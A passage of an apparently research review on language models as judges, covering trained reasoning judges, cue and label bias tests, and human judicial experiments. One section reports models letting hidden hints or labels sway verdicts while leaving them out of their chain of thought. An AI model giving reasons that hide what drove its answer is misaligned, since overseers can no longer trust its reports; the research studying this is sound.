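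But the judges had the correct answer in the prompt, so they only had to compare each answer with it. They also reasoned a little even on the low setting. For most items, the researchers treated a verdict shared by at least 90% of the judges as correct, so an error that nearly all the judges made would count as correct too. On the 47 items where the judges were more divided, changing the reasoning effort altered 13.5% of verdicts but hardly changed accuracy, so more reasoning apparently introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

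### Training a judge to reason about scores

Reasoning models learn from problems in mathematics and code, but developers can also train a model to judge. When the judge gives a score, the details of that training matter a lot. Ordinary training treats a score as just another word, so it ignores how far a wrong score is from the right one. If the right score is 1, a model that gives 60% probability to 1 and 40% to 2 gets the same penalty as a model that gives 60% to 1 and 40% to 5.

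Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, used a penalty suited to numerical scores, which is the squared distance between the right score and the probability-weighted average of the possible scores. In the example, the averages are 1.4 and 2.6, so the penalties are 0.4² = 0.16 and 1.6² = 2.56.

TRACT combines this penalty with written reasoning. A model first learns from reasoning that GPT-4 wrote to accompany about 100,000 scores. It then writes its own reasoning for the same items, and the researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on that text and the original scores. The point of the extra round is to train the judge on the sort of reasoning it will actually produce. These are the average correlations with reference scores on four test sets, for judges trained from Mistral-7B:

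| Training | Score alone | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, likeliest score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Numeric penalty, average score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Reasoning helped under both penalties, but changing the penalty helped more. With the numeric penalty, reasoning added only 0.027 to the correlation, and about two thirds of that gain came from one of the four test sets. A judge trained only on GPT-4's reasoning, without the extra round, had a correlation of 0.556, well below the 0.623 of the judge that gave only a score. GPT-4 also supplied the training scores, so these judges were learning to agree with GPT-4 rather than with people.

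### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a judge without examples of reasoning, because the reward depends only on the verdict. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models this way. Most of the reward was for ranking two answers in the same order as the reference, with smaller amounts for giving scores close to the reference scores. The paper compared these models with the same models trained the usual way, to imitate reference judgments.

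On about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people, the original 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the label 64.0% of the time, the imitator 73.6% and the reinforcement-trained judge 78.3%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, agreed 78.7% of the time. The gain over imitation was larger in subject areas where more of the comparisons required reasoning, though there were only five areas. An extra reward for longer reasoning did not improve agreement, and it lowered the score on a measure that gives wins, losses and ties equal weight.

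In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges. For open-ended questions as well as mathematics, they needed pairs of answers in which the better one was known. They had a model distort each question, generated an answer to the distorted version, and counted that answer as the worse one. The judges earned the full reward only if they chose correctly with the answers in both orders. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the answers they were judging. These reference answers are much like the ones that helped most with grading mathematics in *Rethinking LLM Judges*, except that the judge produces them itself.

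The table shows the percentage of correct choices on two large test sets. One has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and the other is made up of people's preferences between chatbot replies.

| Judge | Right or wrong answers | People's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| The same model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 71.1 | 66.1 |
| J1-70B | 72.9 | 66.3 |

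Both kinds of training added between five and seven points on questions with right or wrong answers, but almost nothing on questions about people's preferences. The type of question is a likelier explanation for this gap than J1's manufactured training pairs. Those pairs teach a judge to spot off-target answers, not to share people's taste, but the model that imitated R1 never saw them and shows the same pattern. J1's smaller version did gain about four points on both sets of questions, which again suggests that weaker judges benefit more from this training.

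Other teams have used reinforcement learning to fix particular weaknesses. *J4R* (2025) adapts the training so that the order of the answers should not affect the verdict, and *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to use outside tools while they reason.

### Guessing what human raters were thinking

People's own reasons are the obvious thing for a model to learn from on questions of taste, but most datasets of human ratings contain only the ratings, because writing down reasons takes raters much longer. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct the missing reasons. They had a reasoning model rate each item 16 times, writing out its thinking, and kept the first attempt whose rating matched the human one, such as a 2 out of 5 for a story's complexity.

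The researchers used the kept reasoning to train a judge with 8 billion parameters on stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge ranks items in the same order as people and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Ignoring ties, the judge put two items in the same order as people about 64% of the time, up from 60%. A judge trained on the ratings alone scored 0.191, no better than before training. This comparison is slightly unfair to training on ratings alone, because the original model already reasoned before answering and that training taught it to stop.

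The changes varied widely around the average. Tau rose from 0.177 to 0.463 for the complexity of short stories but fell from 0.275 to 0.048 for how engaging they were.

Zhang and colleagues also used the reasoning with models they couldn't retrain. They had a model turn the common patterns in the reasoning into a more detailed rating guide, which they gave to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two others. Average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the four models agreed with one another more. For story complexity, the original guide described a 2 as little more than having "few elaborate elements". The new one listed what to look for and described a 2 as having few elements, which are underdeveloped or disconnected. This may be the more useful result, since anyone can read and dispute a written guide.

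Some companies reveal only a summary of a model's thinking, so the researchers also tried showing a model the human rating and asking it to explain how someone could have reached it. Guides built from these explanations gave a smaller improvement on stories and news summaries, and a slightly larger one on chatbot replies. Neither method recovers what the raters thought. Two people can give a story a 2 for different reasons, and the method keeps whichever reason the model produced first. For the stories, summaries and translations, the researchers had also dropped the items on which raters disagreed most.

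### When people don't agree on the answer

Reasoning appeared to make a model judge less accurate on long documents that experts had judged, but the whole drop came from scientific surveys. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other texts averaging over 9,000 tokens. With a plain prompt, its average accuracy was 54.6% without reasoning and 49.8% with it. On the surveys, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 45.5% for judgments of content and from 57.3% to 39.0% for judgments of structure. On the other five datasets, it averaged 52.6% without reasoning and 52.8% with it. The survey results rest on only 41 topics, and the surveys were by far the longest documents, so their length rather than their subject may explain the drop.

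On creative writing, reasoning raised accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9%, or about 12 more correct choices out of 526, which could be due to chance. Those items came from the dataset in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which pairs pieces of similar length without obvious errors, so they differ mostly in style and originality. Fourteen model judges averaged 53.9% on that dataset, barely better than guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had no advantage.

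The same study reports 81.8% in English for the best of three judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing, compared with an average of 52.7% for models trained to output a score directly. The other two reasoning judges scored between 50% and 63% across English and Chinese, about the same range as the better score-only models. The score-only average is also doubtful, because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best judge's result shows that training can capture this sort of taste, but not that the reasoning was responsible.

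Moral questions have no reference verdicts, so researchers instead ask whether reasoning makes models agree more. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models with and without reasoning. Agreement between the models (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was almost the same in the two modes, at 0.78 and 0.79. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Three of the five models also became more consistent in how they judged people from different demographic groups, and none became less so. Like Liu's test with the bribe, this check can detect an improper influence even when nobody knows the right verdict. With reasoning on, the models used from 33 reasoning tokens per question (Claude) to 2,639 (Qwen3.5), so the setting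 meant very different things for different models.

### Why prompted and trained reasoning give different results

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that small models scored answers more accurately without an explanation, while Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning improved a small model by nearly 20 points on some items. The judging format explains part of the conflict. The Qwen 3 judges chose between two answers, a format in which the small models in the earlier study also did better with an explanation.

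The format matters because explaining first narrows the spread of scores, which does little harm when the judge only has to name a winner.

The text also differs. A brief explanation tends to follow one line of thought to its end, while trained reasoning can recompute a sum and change direction, as in the problem about factors of 7. The Qwen 3 judges did better with trained reasoning than with a short explanation on items that had something to recompute.

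The TRACT experiments reproduce the disagreement with a single model. With ordinary training, reasoning improves the scores. With the numeric penalty, reasoning copied from GPT-4 makes them worse, while reasoning in the model's own words makes them slightly better. A researcher could therefore conclude that reasoning helps or that it hurts, depending on which comparison they ran.

It is unclear whether trained reasoning also narrows a judge's scores. Researchers could test this by having a model score answers one at a time, with its reasoning switched on and then off, and averaging its possible scores in each case. If the scores without reasoning were better, the loss of spread would be a drawback of any reasoning before a score. If they were worse, the problem in the earlier study would have come from short, weak explanations.

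## Do written reasons show what actually decided the verdict?

Reasoning can make a model judge more accurate and still leave out what influenced its verdict. The same is true of people. Reading their reasons more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because an opinion written to defend a hunch can look just like one whose reasoning led its author to the result. Hutcheson's patent opinion is an example.

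Experiments offer a way around this problem. Researchers can vary a detail that should not affect the verdict, as Liu did with the stolen bribe, and then examine both the verdicts and the reasons. If the detail changes the verdicts, faithful reasons would mention it. Researchers can also change something judges say they rely on, such as a precedent. If the verdicts stay the same, the precedent probably did not decide them.

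### One appeal, two generals

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, ran both kinds of test on 32 US federal judges. Each judge had just under an hour to decide an appeal at the international tribunal that tried war crimes from the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in neighbouring Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. Both sides agreed on the facts, including that he had not aimed his help at the crimes themselves. They disagreed about whether the law required this, a condition that lawyers call "specific direction". (Posner and Saran later gave GPT-4o the same case.)

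Some judges, chosen at random, read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had mocked the tribunal. The prosecution's brief quoted him as saying that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The others read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers stressed his deep regret at the bloodshed. A court may consider a defendant's attitude and later conduct when it sets a sentence, but they have no bearing on whether he aided the crimes.

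Each judge also received one of two precedents from the tribunal's appeal chamber. One favoured the general by describing aiding and abetting as help "specifically directed" to a crime, though the chamber was mainly defining a different offence. The other favoured the prosecution by rejecting the requirement of specific direction after a long discussion, though the accused in that case had helped members of his own army. Neither precedent settled the appeal. Law professors surveyed about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

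The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction, counted from the votes in the study's *Online Appendix*.

| | Precedent favours the general | Precedent favours the prosecution | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful Croat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Hostile Serb | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The results were the opposite of what the professors had predicted. The rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The precedent made no detectable difference, though judges upheld the conviction slightly more often when it favoured the general.

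The general's personality may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions also differed in nationality and place. The Serb's allies had besieged Sarajevo, and the Croat's had shelled Mostar. American judges may have been influenced by remembering more about Sarajevo. That would still be improper, since the agreed facts described the two sieges in the same words.

### What the judges wrote

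The judges had to sketch their reasons in a paragraph, and all but three did. Those reasons almost never mention the defendant's characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn say they never do, but one judge who upheld the Croat's conviction referred to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over" and dismissed it. None of the judges who convicted the Serb mentioned his remark about Serbia's enemies.

The precedent, by contrast, appears in 20 of the 32 entries. Ten of these judges followed it and ten declined to, about what one would expect if it had no influence. Their treatment of it depended on which defendant they had. When the precedent went against the Serb, all five judges who discussed it followed it. When it favoured him, five of the six who discussed it rejected it, for example because the defence had quoted it out of context or because the passage was dicta (remarks that the earlier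 court did not need to make and that do not bind later courts). When it went against the Croat, three of the six who discussed it found a reason not to follow it.

These are ordinary legal arguments. The passage in the general's favour was an aside, and the precedent against him did concern a different relationship between an officer and the killers. A reader who saw only one of these paragraphs would find little wrong with it. The pattern is visible only when the paragraphs are compared, and a losing party never sees the opinion the same judge would have written if that party had been more likeable.

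The experiment doesn't show which judges were swayed. A gap of 45 points means that at least 45 in every 100 such judges would have voted differently with the other defendant. The rest may have voted the same way with either defendant, so their written reasons may be accurate even though they don't mention the defendant's character. The gap also doesn't show that anyone was hiding something. A judge who felt a little less patient with the Serb's lawyers, and so found their argument weaker, could sincerely report that the argument was weak.

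The written reasons did reveal one kind of mistake. Three judges wrote paragraphs that supported the opposite of their recorded vote, probably because they had pressed the wrong button. With those votes corrected, 9 of 17 judges upheld the Croat's conviction and 14 of 15 upheld the Serb's, so the gap falls from 45 points to 40. The reasons did not reveal the larger influence on the votes.

The setting may have encouraged legalistic answers. The invitation told judges that the study was about legal reasoning and the role of legal materials, and a paragraph leaves little room to discuss anything else. In a full opinion, judges would probably describe the general's conduct since the war, but they seem less likely to concede that it had affected their ruling on specific direction.

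### A smaller effect in other countries

The American result was large but the sample was small, so it needed repeating. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues gave the case to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States (*Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, 2020; published in a law journal as *Judges in the Lab*, 2021). Judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic general's (p = 0.06).

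The 299 judges include 29 from the American experiment, so this is not a separate replication. If the gap among those 29 was still about 45 points, the gap among the other 270 must have been around five points. The effect of a defendant's character is therefore probably much smaller than the first study suggested, at least outside the United States.

Other results also count against a general rule that sympathy sways judges. Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy for a party mattered in their car accident experiment. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war crimes appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students responded to the precedent and not to the defendant, the reverse of what the judges did. Written reasons that don't mention sympathy are complete if it had no influence on the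 decision.

The seven-country study gives better evidence about reasons that judges do cite. Outside the United States, some judges received a third, much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision to clear the general in the same case. These judges upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges given the precedent that favoured the prosecution, and that difference could be due to chance.

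If the written reasons were faithful, the precedent should have mattered most to the judges who mentioned it. Among those judges the difference was eleven points, about twice as large, though it too could be due to chance (p = 0.14). A citation may therefore be a weak sign that a precedent affected the verdict.

Spamann and colleagues doubted from the start that opinions are good evidence of how judges think, since judges must "project a certain image" to keep their authority. They also had the computer track which document each judge had on screen. The written reasons averaged 262 words in France and 94 in the United States, but judges in all seven countries tended to read the documents in a similar order, beginning with the facts and the briefs and turning to the precedent later. A reading log doesn't show what persuaded a judge, but judges have less control over it than over what they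 write.

### An influence that judges may not cite

The reading log was most useful in China, where the Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a small set of officially edited "Guiding Cases" (92 by the end of 2017). In surveys, most Chinese judges say that precedent plays little or no role in their decisions.

In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war crimes appeal to 48 judges. Of the judges given the strongest precedent for the general, 60% overturned his conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the other two. The judges spent 13% of their time reading their precedent and 4% reading statutes, and 68% opened the precedent before the statute. But only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

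So the American judges often cited a precedent that made no measurable difference to them, and most of the Chinese judges left out one that apparently did. Both results fit the explanation that judges learn what a respectable opinion should discuss, which includes precedents in the United States but not in China. Written reasons follow these local rules about what counts as a reason, so they can differ from what decided the verdict.

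The Chinese judges' omission is also easier to excuse than silence about a defendant's character. Relying on an earlier decision by the same court is a legitimate way to decide a case, and the judges left it out of their reasons from habit or obedience (the ban covers Chinese courts, but they were playing judges of an international one). A court that wanted fuller reasons could partly achieve this by changing what judges are allowed to write, though that wouldn't help with influences that nobody could defend in public.

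The size of the effect is uncertain because the 48 judges were split among three precedents, leaving a small group behind each percentage. In the seven-country study, which includes nearly all of these judges, the effect of precedent was barely detectable.

### Putting labels on equal work

Model judges are easier to test. A human judge who has decided the Serb's appeal will remember it when deciding the Croat's, but a researcher can give a model the same item with and without the irrelevant detail and compare the two verdicts.

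In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models each judge 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The researchers then added labels. One summary appeared as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software that builds a summary by picking out sentences. In another version they swapped the labels, and in a third they used a placebo, an official-looking badge that carried no information. They call a judge "cue-invariant" if the label makes no difference once the texts are fixed:

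P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

The same should hold for the explanation, because the judge has no new grounds to offer if the texts are identical and only the label has changed.

They compared three ways of judging a pair of summaries. An ordinary judge gave a verdict and two to four sentences of explanation. A criteria-based judge did the same, with added instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. An evidence-first judge had to write notes on each of those criteria, quoting the passages that supported them, before giving any verdict. It then used only the notes to score both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and added up the scores.

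The placebo badge easily swayed the ordinary judges. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B preferred the first summary in 54% of pairs, close to an even split and reasonable for equal texts. With the badge, that share rose to 96%. Mistral-7B's share rose from 55% to 100%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 46% to 23%.

#### Changing the verdict after a correction

In one test, a judge gave its verdict with the labels swapped, then learned the original labels and judged again. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of verdicts that changed. The last column shows how often the evidence-first judge called a tie while the labels were swapped.

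| Judge | Ordinary | Criteria-based | Evidence-first | Evidence-first, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 | 88 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 | 90 |

The summaries did not change between the two verdicts. Anything the judge wrote about the accuracy or fluency of its first choice was still as true when it switched, so those qualities can't have decided the verdict.

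It is less clear that the labels decided the verdict. Under ordinary judging, Mistral chose "summary 1" in all 1,000 pairs, both with the original labels and with the labels swapped. If summary 1 was the same text both times, the labels did not affect Mistral's choice, and its later changes of verdict were probably a reaction to the correction itself. A model told that its information was wrong may treat its answer as wrong too. But if "summary 1" means whichever text carried the language-model label, Mistral chose the text with that label every time, and switching after the correction is what we would expect if the label decided the verdict. The paper's definitions fit the first reading better, and parts of its commentary fit the second.

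The evidence-first judges look far steadier, but they called most pairs a tie, so they seldom had a preference to reverse. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, and the ordinary judges never gave it, although their prompt allowed it. But a useless judge that called every pair a tie would also pass this test perfectly.

To rule that out, researchers should also test pairs in which one summary really is better, and check that the judge still picks it whatever the label. Liu ran a similar check with the waiter who stole, whose earlier conviction should lengthen his sentence. The evidence-first judges weren't fully consistent either. Gemma called 92% of pairs a tie but changed 22% of its verdicts, so it must have gone from a tie to a preference in at least 14% of pairs.

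#### Reading the explanations

Tapwal and colleagues also looked for traces of the labels in the explanations. For pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without swapped labels, they used software to measure whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of one label or the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 for leaning towards the favoured label, Mistral's explanations scored about 0.43, Llama's between 0.25 and 0.35, and the other three models' 0.10 or less. So some models' explanations were worded to suit the label even when it had not changed the verdict.

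This measure is most useful as a warning that something other than the texts is shaping the explanation. It doesn't quite test whether the explanation admits the label's influence. A judge that wrote "I preferred this one because a language model produced it" would score as heavily label-aligned, yet that explanation might be more faithful than a paragraph about fluency.

A second measure, of how much explanations changed when the label changed, is harder to accept. All five models score 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical explanations and 0.5 means unrelated ones. Two explanations about the same pair of summaries shouldn't be near-opposites. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported values may be that share instead.

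#### Padding and a confident tone

Tapwal and colleagues then either padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone, without changing its facts. They expected judges to reward the added length and describe it as detail, or to reward the assertive tone and describe it as precision.

| | Ordinary | Criteria-based | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that moved towards the padded summary (percentage points) | 4 to 11 | 9 to 14 | 0 to 2 |
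| Explanations that echo the padding (%) | 30 to 55 | 48 to 70 | 15 to 26 |
| Verdicts that moved towards the confident summary (percentage points) | 4 to 11 | 8 to 14 | 0 to 2 |
| Explanations that echo the tone (%) | 48 to 67 | 50 to 70 | 18 to 26 |

The ranges cover the five models. Both tricks swayed criteria-based judging most easily. A list of criteria may make bias worse by giving a judge acceptable terms to justify it. A judge that favors long answers can call them complete, and one that favors a firm tone can call it fluent. Biased human judges can use legal terms in the same way.

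However, the criteria-based judges may not have reasoned before deciding. The paper describes them as writing notes and scores on each criterion first, but the prompt it prints asks for the verdict first. If that prompt was the one used, the explanation can't have affected the verdict. On that evidence, naming some criteria in the prompt made small models easier to mislead, but working through the criteria in writing might not do the same.

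Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and did not repeat the experiments with different random settings. With 1,000 pairs per model, this hardly matters for the gap between changing 80% of verdicts and changing 15%. It matters more for the gap between ordinary and criteria-based judging, where the ranges overlap. The models judged only summaries, and with seven to nine billion parameters they were much weaker than the models companies now use as judges. Tapwal and colleagues treat cue-invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

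### Hints that a chain of thought leaves out

A model trained to reason writes a much longer account of its thinking, which might make that account more complete. The best-known test of this uses exam questions. Researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt, find the questions where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The "reveal rate" is the share of those questions where it does. If a hint changed 50 answers and the model acknowledged it in 10 of them, the reveal rate would be 20%.

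Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often relied on hidden cues of this kind and left them out of their step-by-step explanations. In their review of the research, Tapwal and colleagues note a similar finding in a 2025 Anthropic report by Chen, Benton and colleagues. State-of-the-art reasoning models seldom mentioned a hint, even when it had clearly influenced their answer.

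This is quite similar to the war crimes experiment. The hint corresponds to the defendant's character, and the chain of thought gives a plausible route to the answer without mentioning the hint. One advantage over the human experiment is that researchers can run the same question with and without the hint, find the particular answers that changed, and read the reasoning given for each one.

A reasoning judge influenced by a cue, such as a note that most people preferred one answer, might also leave that cue out of its written reasons. The findings on exam hints may not carry over fully, though, because a hint gives away the answer, while most cues that mislead judges, such as length or formatting, only tilt the comparison. When Jayarao and colleagues planted cues of this kind, a small judge's verdicts changed less often with trained reasoning, so there were fewer influences to leave out.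 They counted changed verdicts but did not check whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue when a verdict changed.

A chain of thought can affect a model's answer. A model that counts the factors of 7 again and then changes its choice has presumably used the calculation. In 2025, Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied when a chain of thought guides the answer and when it describes an answer the model had already reached. Which of these happens seems likely to depend on the task, because a model can't easily predict the result of a long calculation but can easily predict which of two summaries it will choose.

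### Does the reason name the real mistake?

It is simpler to check whether a stated reason is good than whether it decided the verdict. Li and colleagues, who planted errors in answers, also checked the explanations that judges gave when they chose the right answer. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether each explanation identified the relevant error or point of comparison, or merely restated the verdict. The results below are for the pairs that at least one judge had got wrong.

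| Judge | Correct verdicts with a supporting reason (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 | 75 to 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7 | 57 to 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0 | 25 to 100 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 33 to 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.2 | 23 to 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 11 to 78 |

The intervals are so wide because the samples were tiny. The reported figures fit samples of 4 to 13 explanations per judge, so the ranking means little, and Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory. Still, at least one judge picked the right answer and then failed to say what was wrong with the other one. An editor who received a report like that would have no way to check its recommendation, even though it was correct.

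The percentages also make weak judges look better than they are, because they leave out wrong verdicts. GPT-4o-mini gave good reasons for 75% of its correct verdicts, but few of its verdicts on these pairs were correct. Li and colleagues multiplied this rate by each judge's accuracy to estimate how often it gives a correct verdict with a good reason. The result was 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

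The grading was fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with a human checker on 91.7% of 120 explanations. In every disagreement, the model rejected an explanation that the person accepted, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. However, the person could see the model's grades while deciding, which may have raised the agreement rate.

A reason that supports the verdict may still not be the one that decided it. Suppose a judge picks the shorter of two answers because it is shorter, and that answer happens to be correct. Asked to explain, the judge finds the planted error in the longer answer and describes it accurately. Li and colleagues' measure would count that as a success, but the judge would have chosen the shorter answer even if it had been the wrong one.

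The reverse can happen too. "I chose the first answer because it was longer" might be faithful and would still fail the test. It is arguably more useful to someone who wants to improve the judge, because it reveals the bias, but useless to someone who wants to know which answer is better. Researchers therefore need to measure both whether the reason is sound and whether the verdict depended on it.

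### Grounds fixed in advance

Tapwal and colleagues' evidence-first procedure is meant to achieve both at once. The judge must write down its evidence before stating a preference, and then keep to that evidence. But, like Liu's judges who wrote their reasons first, it may already lean towards one side when it starts to write.

Suppose an evidence-first judge gives summary A 4 for accuracy, 4 for completeness, 3 for conciseness and 4 for fluency, a total of 15. Summary B gets 4, 3, 4 and 3, a total of 14, so A wins. Anyone can check the addition and see that the verdict follows from the scores. The scores are faithful in the narrow sense that they produced the result, which is almost guaranteed if a computer program did the adding.

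A's label might have led the judge to give A a 4 for fluency instead of a 3, which is enough to turn a tie into a win. The printed prompt includes a label beside each summary, so the labels can affect which passages the judge quotes. It could quote A's best sentences and B's worst, and every quotation would still be genuine. The "lock" on the evidence is only an instruction to score from the notes. The summaries and labels remain in the same prompt, so they can still influence the scores.

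If an evidence-first judge gives the same verdict under every label, the label isn't deciding the verdict, but something else missing from the notes still might be. A judge that always chose the summary with more numbers would be consistent across labels, yet its notes could be full of remarks about accuracy. Tests like this one can reveal influences that researchers thought of in advance, but can't rule out others.

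A more direct test is to change the reasons and see whether the verdict changes too. In the example, deleting the notes on fluency would leave both summaries with 11 points, so the judge should call a tie. If it still chose A, its notes did not decide the verdict. Some researchers already use this approach with other explanations. FaithLM, a 2024 method by Chuang and colleagues, checks whether a model's answer changes when the model is given a rationale that contradicts its own, and Lanham and colleagues proposed several measures of how much an answer depends on the chain of thought.

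Nobody can edit a human judge's reasoning directly, but changing the precedent is a rough equivalent. The American judges wrote as if the precedent mattered, but their verdicts did not follow it.

For model judges, a stricter version of the evidence-first procedure would be easy to build. One model could write notes from unlabeled summaries, and another could assign scores from the notes alone. Labels or padding that the notes didn't mention couldn't influence the second model, and a reader could see everything it was given. The first model's choice of quotations could still be biased, but a reader could compare them with the summaries. However, the second model couldn't catch anything the notes missed, and model judges are already poor at spotting omissions.

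Courts can't separate the work as neatly, because the judge who weighs the evidence usually also hears it. But they can keep some facts from the person deciding while those facts have no bearing on the question, such as a defendant's record or a later remark to the press. Withholding the Serb general's remark until sentencing would have protected the ruling on specific direction better than asking the judges to explain that ruling.

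## Do people and models who read the reasons catch more mistakes?

An editor who reads a reviewer's reasons can correct a verdict based on a misread table, but only if they notice the misreading. A good explanation could also do harm by persuading the editor to accept a verdict they would otherwise have doubted. Experiments have found both effects in people and in language models.

### Accepting a court's decision

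Simon and Scurich (2011), in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, asked members of the public to rate how acceptable they found court decisions with different kinds of reasons. Readers found a decision more acceptable when the judge admitted that both sides had good points. They also found a decision with no reasons more acceptable than one with a single curt reason. Perhaps a curt reason gives people something to object to, and when there are no reasons they can assume that the judge thought the case through. Readers who agreed with the outcome tended to accept the decision whatever the reasons.

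Balanced reasons could help a court that wants the public to accept its decisions, but they don't necessarily help readers tell a good decision from a bad one, since a judge who has misread a statute can still discuss both sides' arguments respectfully. Suppose readers accept 70 out of 100 correct decisions and 50 out of 100 wrong ones. If balanced reasons raise those numbers to 85 and 65, the gap is still 20, and readers now object to only 35 of the wrong decisions instead of 50. Reasons help readers catch mistakes only if they widen the gap, for example by raising the first number to 85 and cutting the second to 35. Nobody seems to have tested this with court opinions that contain known errors.

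*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests this more directly, using language models' reasoning about moral questions, some of it flawed. People's trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error. When the verdict was wrong, they reported more errors, even in reasoning that had none. They also missed omissions more often than contradictions or made-up facts. Li and colleagues planted errors and found the same weakness in model judges.

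### Showing a model the reasoning behind an answer

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten models as judges of other models' answers. The judge saw a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that the answering model had written first, and had to say whether it was certain that the answer was correct. They counted "uncertain" as a rejection. They used 500 questions from each of two factual and two mathematical sets, and classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and the other seven as weak.

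The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each of four judges accepted on one of the factual sets. The percentages are the paper's figures, which are shares of all answers, divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, alone | Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, alone | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
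| Qwen3-8B (weak) | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

Two of the strong judges used the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, to catch more mistakes. Such reasoning can give a careful reader clues. When the question was what year Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B's final answer was 1958, but its reasoning included a remark that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer. DeepSeek's reasoning, however, misled every judge in the table. Tu and colleagues suspect that it looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

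Claude also rejected more of Qwen3-8B's correct answers when it saw the reasoning, 44% compared with about 9% when it saw the answers alone. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%, because more than three quarters of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong. If half of them had been right, the same rejection rates would have lowered Claude's accuracy from about 81% to 74%.

A weak judge can also look accurate when most of the answers it judges are right. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of easy mathematics problems correctly. When it judged those answers, it approved 74% of them without seeing the reasoning and 99% with it, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But a judge that approved every answer would have scored 94%. On 140 harder problems, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

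#### Breaking the flow, and adding false facts

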